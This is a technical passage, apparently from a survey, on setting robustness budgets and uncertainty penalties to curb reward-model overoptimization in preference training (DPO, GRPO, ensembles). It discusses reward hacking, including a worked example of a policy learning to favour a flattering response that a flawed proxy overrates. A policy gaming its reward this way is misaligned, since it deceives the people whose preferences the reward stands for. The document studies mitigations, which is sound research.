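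A Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so this rule should also apply to training a reward model's last layer. With 100 independent features of variance 1, the percentile is about 11.2, which gives δ = 0.11 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.011 for a million.

The two rules respond very differently to more data:

| Rule | Radius left after collecting 100 times as much data |
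|---|---|
| cover the best parameters | 10% |
| cover the whole distribution, 10 dimensions | 63% |
| cover the whole distribution, 100 dimensions | 95% |

Blanchet and colleagues tested their formula for the radius on linear regression with 300 features and a noise variance of 100, the lowest expected error any model could achieve. With 350 examples, the formula gave a test error of 122.6, compared with 117.3 for cross-validation, which tries many settings and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. Ordinary least squares, which builds in no caution, had an error of 703. With 10,000 examples, the formula gave 106.0 and cross-validation 112.8. The formula therefore did about as well as cross-validation while fitting the model only once. Cross-validation is still the most popular method in practice, according to *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*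 (2021).

Both the radius and its 95% level depend on the assumption that the data come from a logistic model with the given features. Blanchet and colleagues derive the logistic rule under that assumption, and their ambiguity set never changes a label. The rule measures how far chance could have moved the estimate if everything else is right.

### Trading average reward for stability

A 95% guarantee may not be worth having. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) point out in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that confidence levels like 90% or 95% are conventions with no particular connection to good performance on new data.

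They replace the hard radius with a price on divergence and use a robustness parameter that lowers the price as it rises. Each radius corresponds to some value of this parameter. When the parameter is small and the divergence is KL, the robust objective is approximately

average reward − (parameter/2)·variance of the reward

A little robustness improves stability with little loss in average reward, because the variance on new data falls in proportion to the parameter, while the loss is mostly proportional to its square. Halving a small parameter therefore halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss by about three quarters.

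One way to choose the radius is with the bootstrap. Each round draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, solves the robust problem at each candidate radius, and evaluates the solutions on the original data. After many rounds, average reward is plotted against variance, and the radius is chosen near the point where reducing variance further starts to require a large loss of average reward.

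Their portfolio example had ten assets and only 50 months of returns. Setting the parameter to 3 cut the estimated variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. Based on the curve, values between 2 and 5 seemed suitable. Sets with 90% to 99% confidence corresponded to values of 55 to 63, where extra caution lowers expected utility a lot and reduces variance little. Tuning for the average alone would have given a value of zero, which is too low.

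I would expect the same two mistakes in preference training, though the method itself is hard to transfer.

Gotoh and colleagues used 25 to 50 bootstrap samples. With six candidate values, even 25 samples would require training 150 reward models. Their theory also assumes a concave objective, which neural networks don't have.

### Calibrating on past errors

Two methods from 2026 set the radius from a model's past prediction errors. Neither paper deals with preference training, but both are relevant to whether a radius can be chosen from data.

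In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a network to predict a separate radius for each situation, aiming for the 90th percentile of the forecast error. On a portfolio of 20 stocks, the radius grew in volatile periods and shrank in calm ones. It averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for the best fixed radius, with nearly as good returns. But it covered the actual error only 75.5% of the time instead of 90%, because training also rewarded small radii and good decisions. When Guo removed the calibration term from training, coverage dropped to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

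Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, correct the set before choosing its radius. If 30% of held-out outcomes fall below a model's predicted 10th percentile, the model is consistently too optimistic, and a set centered on its predictions needs a large radius just to include the true distribution. Zhou and colleagues use such discrepancies to move the center of the set and rescale its distances, so that the radius has to cover only the remaining uncertainty. They also show that if the model family can't represent the truth, refitting the model on more data can't shrink the required radius below some minimum, while their correction can remove that minimum.

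This method handles outcomes that are single numbers, as rewards are. But to use it, a developer would need held-out observations of the true reward, which are themselves a trusted measure.

### Radii in preference training

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models with a total-variation set on 400,000 comparisons, starting from a language model with 2 billion parameters. They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses:

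| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

A radius of 0.2 had the highest average, but the gain of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error. The gain in reasoning is larger but also quite uncertain. The difference between the first and third rows with the strongest statistical support is the loss of 2.5 points on difficult chat. The experiment does clearly show that too large a radius severely lowers scores.

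In each batch of comparisons, the worst case moves a share δ of the total weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a batch of 64 with δ = 0.2, the easiest fifth of the comparisons get no weight and the hardest one gets about 14 times its usual weight. As δ approaches 1, the model learns from a single comparison per batch. If the hardest comparison is hard because someone labeled it wrongly, this kind of robustness amplifies the mistake.

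The best radius also depended on the training method. With PPO, a radius of 0.1 did best on RewardBench, in a single run. With DPO, the best values were 0.4 on one outside test and 0.8 on another. This much variation between methods trained on the same source of comparisons suggests that the best radius depends on more than how uncertain the data are.

Kim and colleagues put their doubt in the labels for a specific reason. More data reduce the uncertainty about prompts and responses, they argue, but human preferences stay noisy however many people one asks. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that raters prefer one response, and allows any probability p that satisfies

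(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ δ

The worst case moves q by √(δ·q(1 − q)) against the response the policy currently favors, stopping at 0 or 1. With δ = 0.1, an even split can become 66 to 34, while a 99% preference falls only to 96%. This penalizes the policy for being confident where the raters are divided. The method takes almost no extra computation, but it needs graded labels. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO, unless the developer softens the labels by hand.

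They tested it on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 comparisons, with labels from a reward model that they corrupted by flipping preferences. The table gives the share of prompts on which the trained policy's response beat the dataset's preferred response, according to the same reward model:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
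| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

DPO-PRO did best with the smallest radius on clean labels and with the largest on the noisiest labels. At 30% noise, however, both older methods beat DPO-PRO at every radius tested. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, ordinary DPO also beat DPO-PRO on clean labels. To choose among these radii, a developer would have to estimate the noise level, which Kim and colleagues set themselves.

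That estimate can at least be made without a trusted measure. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would imply a split of about 84 to 16. Asking several people about the same pair gives a separate q for that pair.

Xu and colleagues studied a different problem, where a model's users want something other than what the raters wanted. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences from one reward model and evaluated them on different reward objectives. Their Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO consistently outperformed ordinary DPO. They also proved that, for a simplified class of policies, the estimated parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. This guarantee applies to a radius that has already been chosen, and it doesn't provide a way to choose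 one.

### Direct preference optimization as robust optimization

Dr. DPO, the baseline in the table, came from an earlier attempt to connect the KL coefficient with an ambiguity set. In a KL set around the data, the worst-case distribution is proportional to P_n·exp(loss/ν), where ν is the penalty per unit of divergence. The optimal policy, π_ref·exp(R/β), has the same form, so choosing β is equivalent to choosing the radius of a KL set around the reference policy. For small drift, the radius is about σ²/(2β²), where σ² is the variance of the reward on the reference policy's responses. In the three-response example with β = 2, this gives 0.03, close to the actual divergence of 0.04.

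On this reading, DPO was already a form of robust optimization, and Dr. DPO added a second KL set around the comparisons to deal with wrong labels. The equivalence between β and the radius is useful for translating between the two traditions, but it doesn't help in choosing a radius because β is also unknown.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Statistical radii are best justified when sampling error is the main problem. If there are few comparisons, but the raters are right on average and the reward model can represent what they want, a radius that shrinks like 1/√n is principled and easy to compute, and a gold model would add little.

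Collecting more comparisons does not correct systematic errors in the ratings. Suppose, in the three-response example, that people would on reflection rate the good response 3 points above the flattering one, but raters judging at a glance prefer the flattering one 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices learns a gap of 3 points in favor of flattery. The 95% margin of error on this gap is about 0.29 with 1,000 comparisons of the pair and 0.03 with 100,000. The extra data make the interval ten times narrower around the wrong answer, and under any rule that reduces δ as n grows, the developer would trust the reward model more.

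The developer can't fix this by choosing a bigger radius. δ would have to be about 18 for the DPO-PRO set to include the true preference in this example, whereas the largest value in the UltraFeedback experiment was 0.1. At 18, the worst case could completely reverse any preference with less than about 95% support, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the rest of the data.

Cross-validation and the bootstrap both miss bias that the raters share. Held-out comparisons come from the same raters as the training comparisons, so a reward model that has learned this bias still predicts them well. Asking more raters about each pair doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues' minimum radius is the formal counterpart of this problem, and they remove it by observing real outcomes.

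### When the policy changes the distribution

Even a radius that is perfect for the preference data describes only responses from the policies that produced those data. Training then moves the learned policy away from those policies. Xu and colleagues distinguish this shift, which the learning itself causes, from outside changes such as a drift in users' tastes.

In the three-response example, the total-variation distance between the trained policy's responses and the reference policy's is 0.26 at β = 1, which is close to the best setting, and 0.51 at β = 0.5. Mandal and colleagues' reward models had collapsed by a radius of 0.4. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Mandal and colleagues' set surrounds whole comparisons, but they suggest that a radius large enough to cover the policy's shift could easily be too large for training a useful reward model.

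The robust version of PPO doesn't protect against the reward model's errors on new responses, because its ambiguity set covers changes in the prompts. The policy writes new responses during training, and the same reward model scores them. The worst case gives extra weight to prompts where the score, after the KL penalty, is low. If the policy has found an overrated response to a prompt, that prompt has a high score and gets no extra weight.

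Collecting more comparisons of the reference policy's responses would shrink a statistical radius, but those responses would still differ just as much from the current policy's. To keep the true reward inside the set, a developer would have to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses or enlarge the set as the policy drifts.

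## Letting the budget grow as the policy drifts

Wang and colleagues enlarge the ambiguity set as the policy moves away from the reference policy. They measure this drift by KL divergence but don't penalize the policy for it. They argue that a KL penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but doesn't correct the proxy. It can also hold back useful changes, and they point to large training runs on reasoning tasks that succeeded without one. Their method uses drift only to set the amount of distrust, which it then applies by correcting the reward.

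### The Donsker-Varadhan inequality

The reason for tying distrust to drift is an inequality named after the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. Let h be the size of the proxy's error on a response, meaning the absolute difference between its proxy reward and its true reward. For any prompt and any positive number α,

E_π[h] ≤ α·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α·log E_ref[exp(h/α)]

The left side is the average error over the responses the policy gives now. A developer wants this number but can't compute it without the true reward. The first term on the right is the drift multiplied by α, which the developer can measure. The last term depends on the proxy's errors on the reference policy's responses. It is also unknown, but it stays constant during training because the reference policy is frozen.

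Only the drift term changes as training goes on, which suggests the rule

δ = δ₀ + α·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here δ₀ stands in for the unknown constant, and α sets how much distrust each unit of drift adds. Like β, both depend on the scale of the scores.

In the earlier example with three responses, the proxy's errors are 0, 0 and 6, so every term has a known value. With α = 1, the constant is 0.34:

| Policy | KL divergence | Average error | Upper bound from the inequality |
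|---|---|---|---|
| trained with β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| trained with β = 0.5 | 2.68 | 2.74 | 3.02 |
| always flattering | 6.91 | 6.00 | 7.25 |

The bound follows the error closely here, but it doesn't prove that the ambiguity set contains the true reward. The inequality concerns the average error over the policy's own responses, while the set limits the sum of the errors over all possible responses. In the example that sum is 6 throughout training, so a budget that starts near zero leaves the true reward outside the set until δ reaches 6. Wang and colleagues describe the average as an analogue of the sum, so the inequality only motivates the rule.

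### The constant that stays unknown

The exponential in the last term gives rare, large errors a lot of weight. Suppose the proxy overrated the flattering response by 20 instead of 6. The average error on the reference policy's responses would rise only from 0.006 to 0.02, but the constant at α = 1 would rise from 0.34 to 13.1.

The δ₀ needed to keep the inequality valid also depends on α. With the original error of 6, it is 0.04 at α = 2 and 2.5 at α = 0.5. Lowering α therefore requires a larger δ₀, which a developer can easily miss when choosing the two numbers separately.

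Wang and colleagues propose setting δ₀ with a small pilot. They sample responses from the initial policy, score them with both the proxy and a gold reward model, and add up the absolute differences for each prompt. Rescaling the result gives a first guess for δ₀. They then tune α and the other settings on held-out prompts, again using the gold model's scores.

A pilot like this measures ordinary errors well and rare ones badly. In the example, there is a 61% chance that 500 pilot responses would include no flattering answers, which would make the estimate of δ₀ zero.

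The two reward models also need a common scale. If the gold model's scores were exactly twice the proxy's, their rankings would be identical, but the errors measured in the pilot would still be large.

### How fast the budget should grow

A budget proportional to drift is only one possibility. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same inequality to derive the square-root limit on changes in average reward described earlier, and the argument carries over to errors. Suppose the errors on the reference policy's responses have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The unknown constant is then at most the average error plus σ²/(2α). Since the inequality holds for every α, one can pick the best α at each level of drift, which is σ/√(2·KL). The result is

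E_π[h] ≤ E_ref[h] + σ·√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref))

Under this assumption, the error can grow no faster than the square root of the drift. With σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 32, the square-root rule adds 8 to the budget, while the linear rule with α = 1 adds 32. So a linear rule with a fixed α that suits the start of training becomes far too cautious later.

Heavier tails justify a linear rule. For sub-gamma tails, which lie between those of a bell curve and an exponential distribution, Mroueh adds a term c·KL to the bound, where c reflects how heavy the tail is. This term dominates once drift is large. A developer can't tell which rule applies from the typical errors in a pilot, because the two cases differ in the rare errors.

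Mroueh also shows that if the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to drift, the gain in true reward is at most a square-root term minus a linear one. The two terms use the drift of different policies, one optimized for the proxy and the other for the true reward. If those drifts are similar, the bound rises and then falls as drift grows, like the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. This fits the linear rule, although Mroueh assumes the linear growth rather than deriving it.

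### Regret instead of value

With δ chosen, the developer still has to decide what to guard against. The standard robust policy follows what one could call a value rule, since it guards against a low average reward. Wang and colleagues' regret rule instead guards against a large gap to the best response under any reward s in the set:

minimize over π the maximum of [max_y s(x, y) − E_π[s(x, y)]] over all s with ‖s − R‖ ≤ δ

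The idea is much older than RLHF. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies it to planning with uncertain rewards and credits the criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Fiechtner and Blanchet's *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) uses regret because preparing for the worst-case value can make decisions too conservative.

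Regret problems are often much harder to compute, but Wang and colleagues found an exact solution for a single prompt when the set limits the sum of the errors. For the value rule, the worst case takes δ away from the response the policy gives most often. For the regret rule, it adds δ to a single response that the policy gives too rarely. The policies therefore maximize

Value rule: E_π[R] − δ·(highest probability of any response)

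Regret rule: E_π[R] − (highest value of R − δ·π for any response)

The value rule protects against relying on an overrated response. The regret rule protects against neglecting an underrated one. (If the set limits the largest single error instead of the sum, the regret rule gives the same policy at half the radius.)

The argument for regret is that competing policies share much of their uncertainty. Suppose a response makes up 1% of the reward model's training data, and the best policy gives it 20% of the time. The value rule's guarantee multiplies the allowed error by the ratio of these percentages, which is 20. The regret rule's guarantee replaces the 20% with the difference between the best policy and a competitor. If every plausible competitor gives that response between 15% and 25% of the time, the difference is at most 5 percentage points, so the ratio is at most 5 and the guarantee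 is four times as tight.

This advantage can disappear when the plausible competitors behave very differently from the best policy, which is more likely with a large ambiguity set. Both guarantees also assume that the set contains the true reward.

### Spreading probability over close competitors

Suppose a prompt has three responses with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0. When δ is 1 or less, both rules can simply give the top response every time. Larger budgets separate them:

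| δ | Rule | Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Worst-case average | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | value | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | regret | 0.56, 0.39, 0.06 | 2.44 | −0.89 | 3.22 |
| 6 | value | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 5.33 |

Each rule does best on its own criterion, but the value rule loses more proxy reward. It always splits probability equally among the top few responses, however far apart their scores are.

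The regret rule favors higher-scoring responses within the group. At δ = 2, R − δ·π is 3 − 1.5 for the first response and 2 − 0.5 for the second, so both equal 1.5. The third response is below that level at 0, so it gets no probability. Wang and colleagues compare this to filling a container with water. As the budget grows, the common level falls and lower-scoring responses start to receive probability one at a time. Any probability left over goes to the top response.

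With an extremely large budget, the regret rule also approaches equal probabilities for all responses. This is a strange result for a language model, since most possible strings are gibberish. A large β instead returns the policy to the reference policy, which at least writes sensible text.

### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the value rule at the same δ, provided that the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are badly wrong in size. They show that the regret rule puts at least as much probability as the value rule on the proxy's top response, on its top two together, on its top three, and so on. If those really are the best responses, any extra probability on them can't lower the true reward.

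But if the ranking is correct, the best policy is to give the top response every time, and both rules do this at δ = 0. The theorem therefore covers the case where caution is unnecessary, and shows that the regret rule loses less reward than the other rule in that case.

The same proof, reversed, shows that the value rule does at least as well when the proxy ranks the responses exactly backwards, because the rule puts less probability on the responses ranked highest. Most real errors lie between a correct ranking and a reversed one, and the result then depends on which responses the proxy has misplaced.

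In the flattering example, the misplaced response has the highest proxy reward, 4, but a true reward of −2. With δ = 6, just large enough for the set to contain the true reward, the policy trained with the regret rule gives the flattering response 83% of the time and earns an average true reward of −1.50. The policy trained with the value rule gives each response a third of the time and earns −0.33. Both do worse than the untrained policy, which earns 0.40.

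Letting the budget grow with drift doesn't fix the regret rule here. With α = 10 and δ₀ = 0, the policy and its budget are consistent with each other at δ ≈ 23, where the policy still gives the flattering response 43% of the time. No budget, however large, brings that below a third. The reference policy gave this response only one time in a thousand, but the exact rule uses the reference policy only to measure drift, not as a guide to which response is better. Actual training starts from the reference policy and can reinforce only the responses it samples, so it might not reach this outcome.

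### From the exact rule to training

No one can list every possible response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues approximate the rule within GRPO. For each prompt they sample 16 responses and compute p, each response's share of the group's total probability. They also rescale δ to the group size.

A "hard" version adds δ to the score of the response with the highest R − δ·p. A "soft" version spreads the bonus over the group, using weights that depend on exp((R − δ·p)/τ). The temperature τ controls how evenly the bonus is spread. GRPO then normalizes the adjusted scores as usual. The update treats δ as a constant, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for reducing its drift. The extra computation is negligible compared with that needed to generate the responses.

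The default fixed budget is 40, which makes the hard bonus very large. If all 16 scores were equal before the bonus, the chosen response would have a normalized score of 3.9 and each of the others −0.26. A one-point difference between two of the others would shrink to about 0.1 after normalization.

The soft bonus can have the opposite problem. Under the published formula with δ = 5 and τ = 2, the bonuses in a group of two responses with equal scores add up to 5 if the responses are equally probable, but only to 0.11 if one is 99 times as probable as the other. Responses of a hundred tokens often differ in probability by much more than that. The same δ can therefore produce very different amounts of caution in the two versions.

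### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using prompts from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, a larger reward model. After fine-tuning, the proxy's preferences matched the gold model's on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

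Each run had 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and responses of up to 128 tokens. No method used a KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, measured as improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| regret rule, soft bonus, moving budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
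| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| regret rule, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| value rule | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

BSPO is the behavior-supported method mentioned earlier, and InfoRM penalizes responses using a second reward model trained to discard irrelevant information.

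The 0.16 lead over GRPO is more meaningful than it might look, because the table compares peaks, so every method is scored as if it had stopped at its best point. If a KL penalty mostly acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the figures for PPO and GRPO already resemble the results of a well-chosen drift limit. The best version of the regret rule beat both, at a divergence between theirs.

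Some of the lead may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of α and τ for the winning version, while the appendix gives single settings for most of the other methods, such as a variance weight of 1 for the ensemble. They also used the same gold model for tuning and for the final scores.

At δ = 0, the value rule's correction vanishes and it becomes ordinary GRPO, which peaked at 1.27. A search that included small budgets should therefore have found a peak of at least about 1.27 for the value rule. Its result of 0.79 shows that it did badly at the budget it was given, and Wang and colleagues describe no search for a better one. The result is good evidence that a large δ harms the value rule more than the other rule, but weak evidence about how the two compare when each has its best δ.

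The experiment also used a small policy, with half a billion parameters. A much larger policy may find different flaws in the reward model, and the experiment doesn't show whether the best α would carry over to it.

### Fixed and moving budgets

To separate the effects of the method's parts, Wang and colleagues ran the hard and soft bonuses with a fixed budget of 40 and with a moving budget. Across the range of drift, moving budgets gave better gold rewards than the fixed budget and soft bonuses gave better gold rewards than hard ones, with the soft bonus and moving budget together doing best.

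The moving budget in these runs was α times the KL divergence, averaged over the last 20 updates. According to the appendix, it had no starting budget δ₀, so the comparison did not use the pilot that is supposed to set one.

The best α was 10, the highest of the five values tried, and an even higher value might have done better. At α = 10, the budget reaches 40 at a KL divergence of only 4, and about 325 at a divergence of 32.5, where the winning method peaks. The fixed budgets in the search were 10, 20 and 40, so the growing budget was larger than all of them for most of the drift. We can't tell from this experiment whether it helped to let the budget grow or just to have a larger one. Runs with fixed budgets of 100 and 300 would help settle this.

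### Better and worse proxies

Wang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with two other proxies. Overoptimization was more severe, and the methods differed more sharply in performance, when the proxy was the same small reward model without the fine-tuning, which agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs. The methods performed much more alike with a larger reward model, which had 435 million parameters and 95.2% agreement.

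They conclude that the regret rule is most valuable when the proxy is informative but imperfect. With a very poor proxy, noise in the reward limits every method, and with a nearly perfect one there is little left to correct. A single α is unlikely to suit all three proxies, because the Donsker-Varadhan constant depends on the proxy's errors and the KL divergence doesn't. Unless the developer retuned α, the rule would give the 73.6% and 95.2% proxies the same budget increase at the same drift.

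## Penalising responses the reward model is unsure about

A budget tied to drift still applies the same distrust to every response. But a reward model may have learned from thousands of comparisons of ordinary answers and none of strange ones, so many researchers want the distrust to vary by response. They also want to estimate how much distrust each response needs from the reward model itself, since that takes no new labels.

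The KL penalty is a poor substitute for such an estimate because it depends only on how much more often the policy gives a response than the reference policy does. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point out that the penalty is weak for a bad response that the policy rarely gives, and becomes a bonus if the policy gives that response less often than the reference policy does. In the three-response example, an uncertainty penalty would apply in full the first time training samples the flattering answer, when the KL penalty is still zero.

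Suppose that five separately trained reward models give the flattering answer scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and agree about the other two answers. Their average for the flattering answer is still 4, but the variance is 10. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 5, and the answer's score drops to −1:

| β | Average true reward, no uncertainty penalty | Average true reward, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
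| 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | −2.00 | 0.99 |

Lowering β is now safe, and the policy gets nearly all the benefit of the good answer. The penalty doesn't have to correct the full error of 6, because the policy avoids the flattering answer once that answer scores below the others.

This only works if higher uncertainty goes with larger error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Because this is an upper limit, an uncertain response can still be fine, in which case the only harm from the penalty is a missed opportunity. The dangerous case is an overrated response with low uncertainty, which can arise when all the reward models share an error. Singha's tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models.

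### Three rules for an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways to turn the members' scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

Mean rule: average of the R_i

Minimum rule: lowest of the R_i

Variance rule: average of the R_i − λ·(variance of the R_i)

The mean rule isn't cautious, since one member's wildly high score still raises the average. The minimum rule protects the policy as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The variance rule lets the developer choose how heavily to penalise disagreement.

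The minimum rule has no λ to tune, but changing the number of members has the same effect. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of three is on average 0.85σ below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16σ, and the lowest of ten 1.54σ. Adding members makes the rule stricter, even if the reward models are no less reliable.

Both cautious rules can also go wrong because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves each reward model's zero point arbitrary. If one member of a five-model ensemble has scores that sit 10 points below the others', the minimum rule will nearly always return that member's score, and the other four will rarely affect the result. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls every member's scores toward zero, and describes this as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. *Provably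 avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO, where each member is a policy and its log ratio to the reference policy serves as the reward. It subtracts a baseline from each member's reward before taking the minimum, and computes that baseline on data outside the member's training set.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

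The evidence that made ensembles popular comes from experiments with a gold model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and in half the experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

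The experiments used reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

In this experiment, overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of performance. Using a single reward model instead of the ensemble required β = 0.2, which greatly reduced gold reward.

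Most reasonable values of λ worked well, though 0.5 did best for best-of-n. Ensembles with four members did about as well as those with five and noticeably better than those with three. The penalty also limited disagreement among members, as intended. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1.

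I would be careful about relying on this tolerance elsewhere. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an ensemble with λ = 1 did worse than plain GRPO. A value of 1 may have been a bad choice for that setup, but that would mean λ does need tuning.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate the same quantity. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, for example the members' scores with equal weight. A cautious developer can replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, at a price of β per unit of KL divergence between them. The worst case has an exact value:

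minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The worst-case Q multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight to the low scores. When β is very large, the weights barely shift and the value is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, which gives the minimum rule. If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

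Real ensembles needn't look like bell curves. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten members, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 2 and the two give it −1, so that the mean is 1.4 and the variance 1.6:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact value | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
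| 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.68 | −2.60 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −0.92 | −14.60 |

At β = 1 the variance rule penalises the response too little, because variance is the same whether the outlying scores are high or low, and here they are all low. The rule matches the exact value at β = 0.5 only by coincidence. At β = 0.2 it gives −2.6, although no member scored the response below −1. No reweighting of the members' scores could produce a number that low, and the exact value can never fall below the lowest score.

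Despite this, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and a handful of members gives little information about the shape of p beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough. For scores that follow a bell curve, its relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is about 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201.

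With five ensemble members, about 9% of responses get a variance estimate less than a quarter of the true value. The members stay frozen while the policy trains, so these responses stay underpenalized and training has time to shift the policy toward them.

The same mathematics can also justify a bonus for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating the policy as the solution to a Bayesian inference problem. It adds σ²/(2β) for uncertainty instead of subtracting it. In the example at β = 1, the suspect response would be worth 1.79, more than its average score. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from uncertainty alone.

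### Whether to tie λ to β

Setting λ = 1/(2β) is attractive because it leaves the developer one number to choose instead of two, and λ adjusts correctly when the developer rescales β to suit the scores.

But the two coefficients serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues tie them together only for simplicity. More generally, the coefficient that penalises pessimism can be c·β, where the developer chooses c, which gives λ = 1/(2cβ).

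The settings in successful experiments correspond to values of c far from 1. The ensemble experiments of 2023 used β = 0.01 in PPO and, in at least one comparison, λ = 0.1. With c = 1, the tied rule would have given λ = 50, so matching that comparison requires c = 500. With the β of 0.001 found in some recent recipes, the tied λ would be 500, and the variance rule could easily give a score far below every ensemble member's.

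Tying λ to the KL penalty can also move λ in a surprising direction. When the *Unpacking DPO and PPO* project weakened the KL penalty for its largest reward models, the formula would have raised λ from 10 to about 15. One could defend the increase on the grounds that a less constrained policy needs more protection, and that better reward models should disagree less anyway. That defence depends on the variance being right in absolute terms, because a λ fixed by formula, unlike a tuned one, can't make up for an ensemble whose variance is consistently four times too small. Hahami and colleagues call calibration essential under their rule, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether any ensemble is calibrated well enough.

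### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Training and running five full reward models is expensive, and the money might be better spent on one larger model. Several methods estimate uncertainty much more cheaply.

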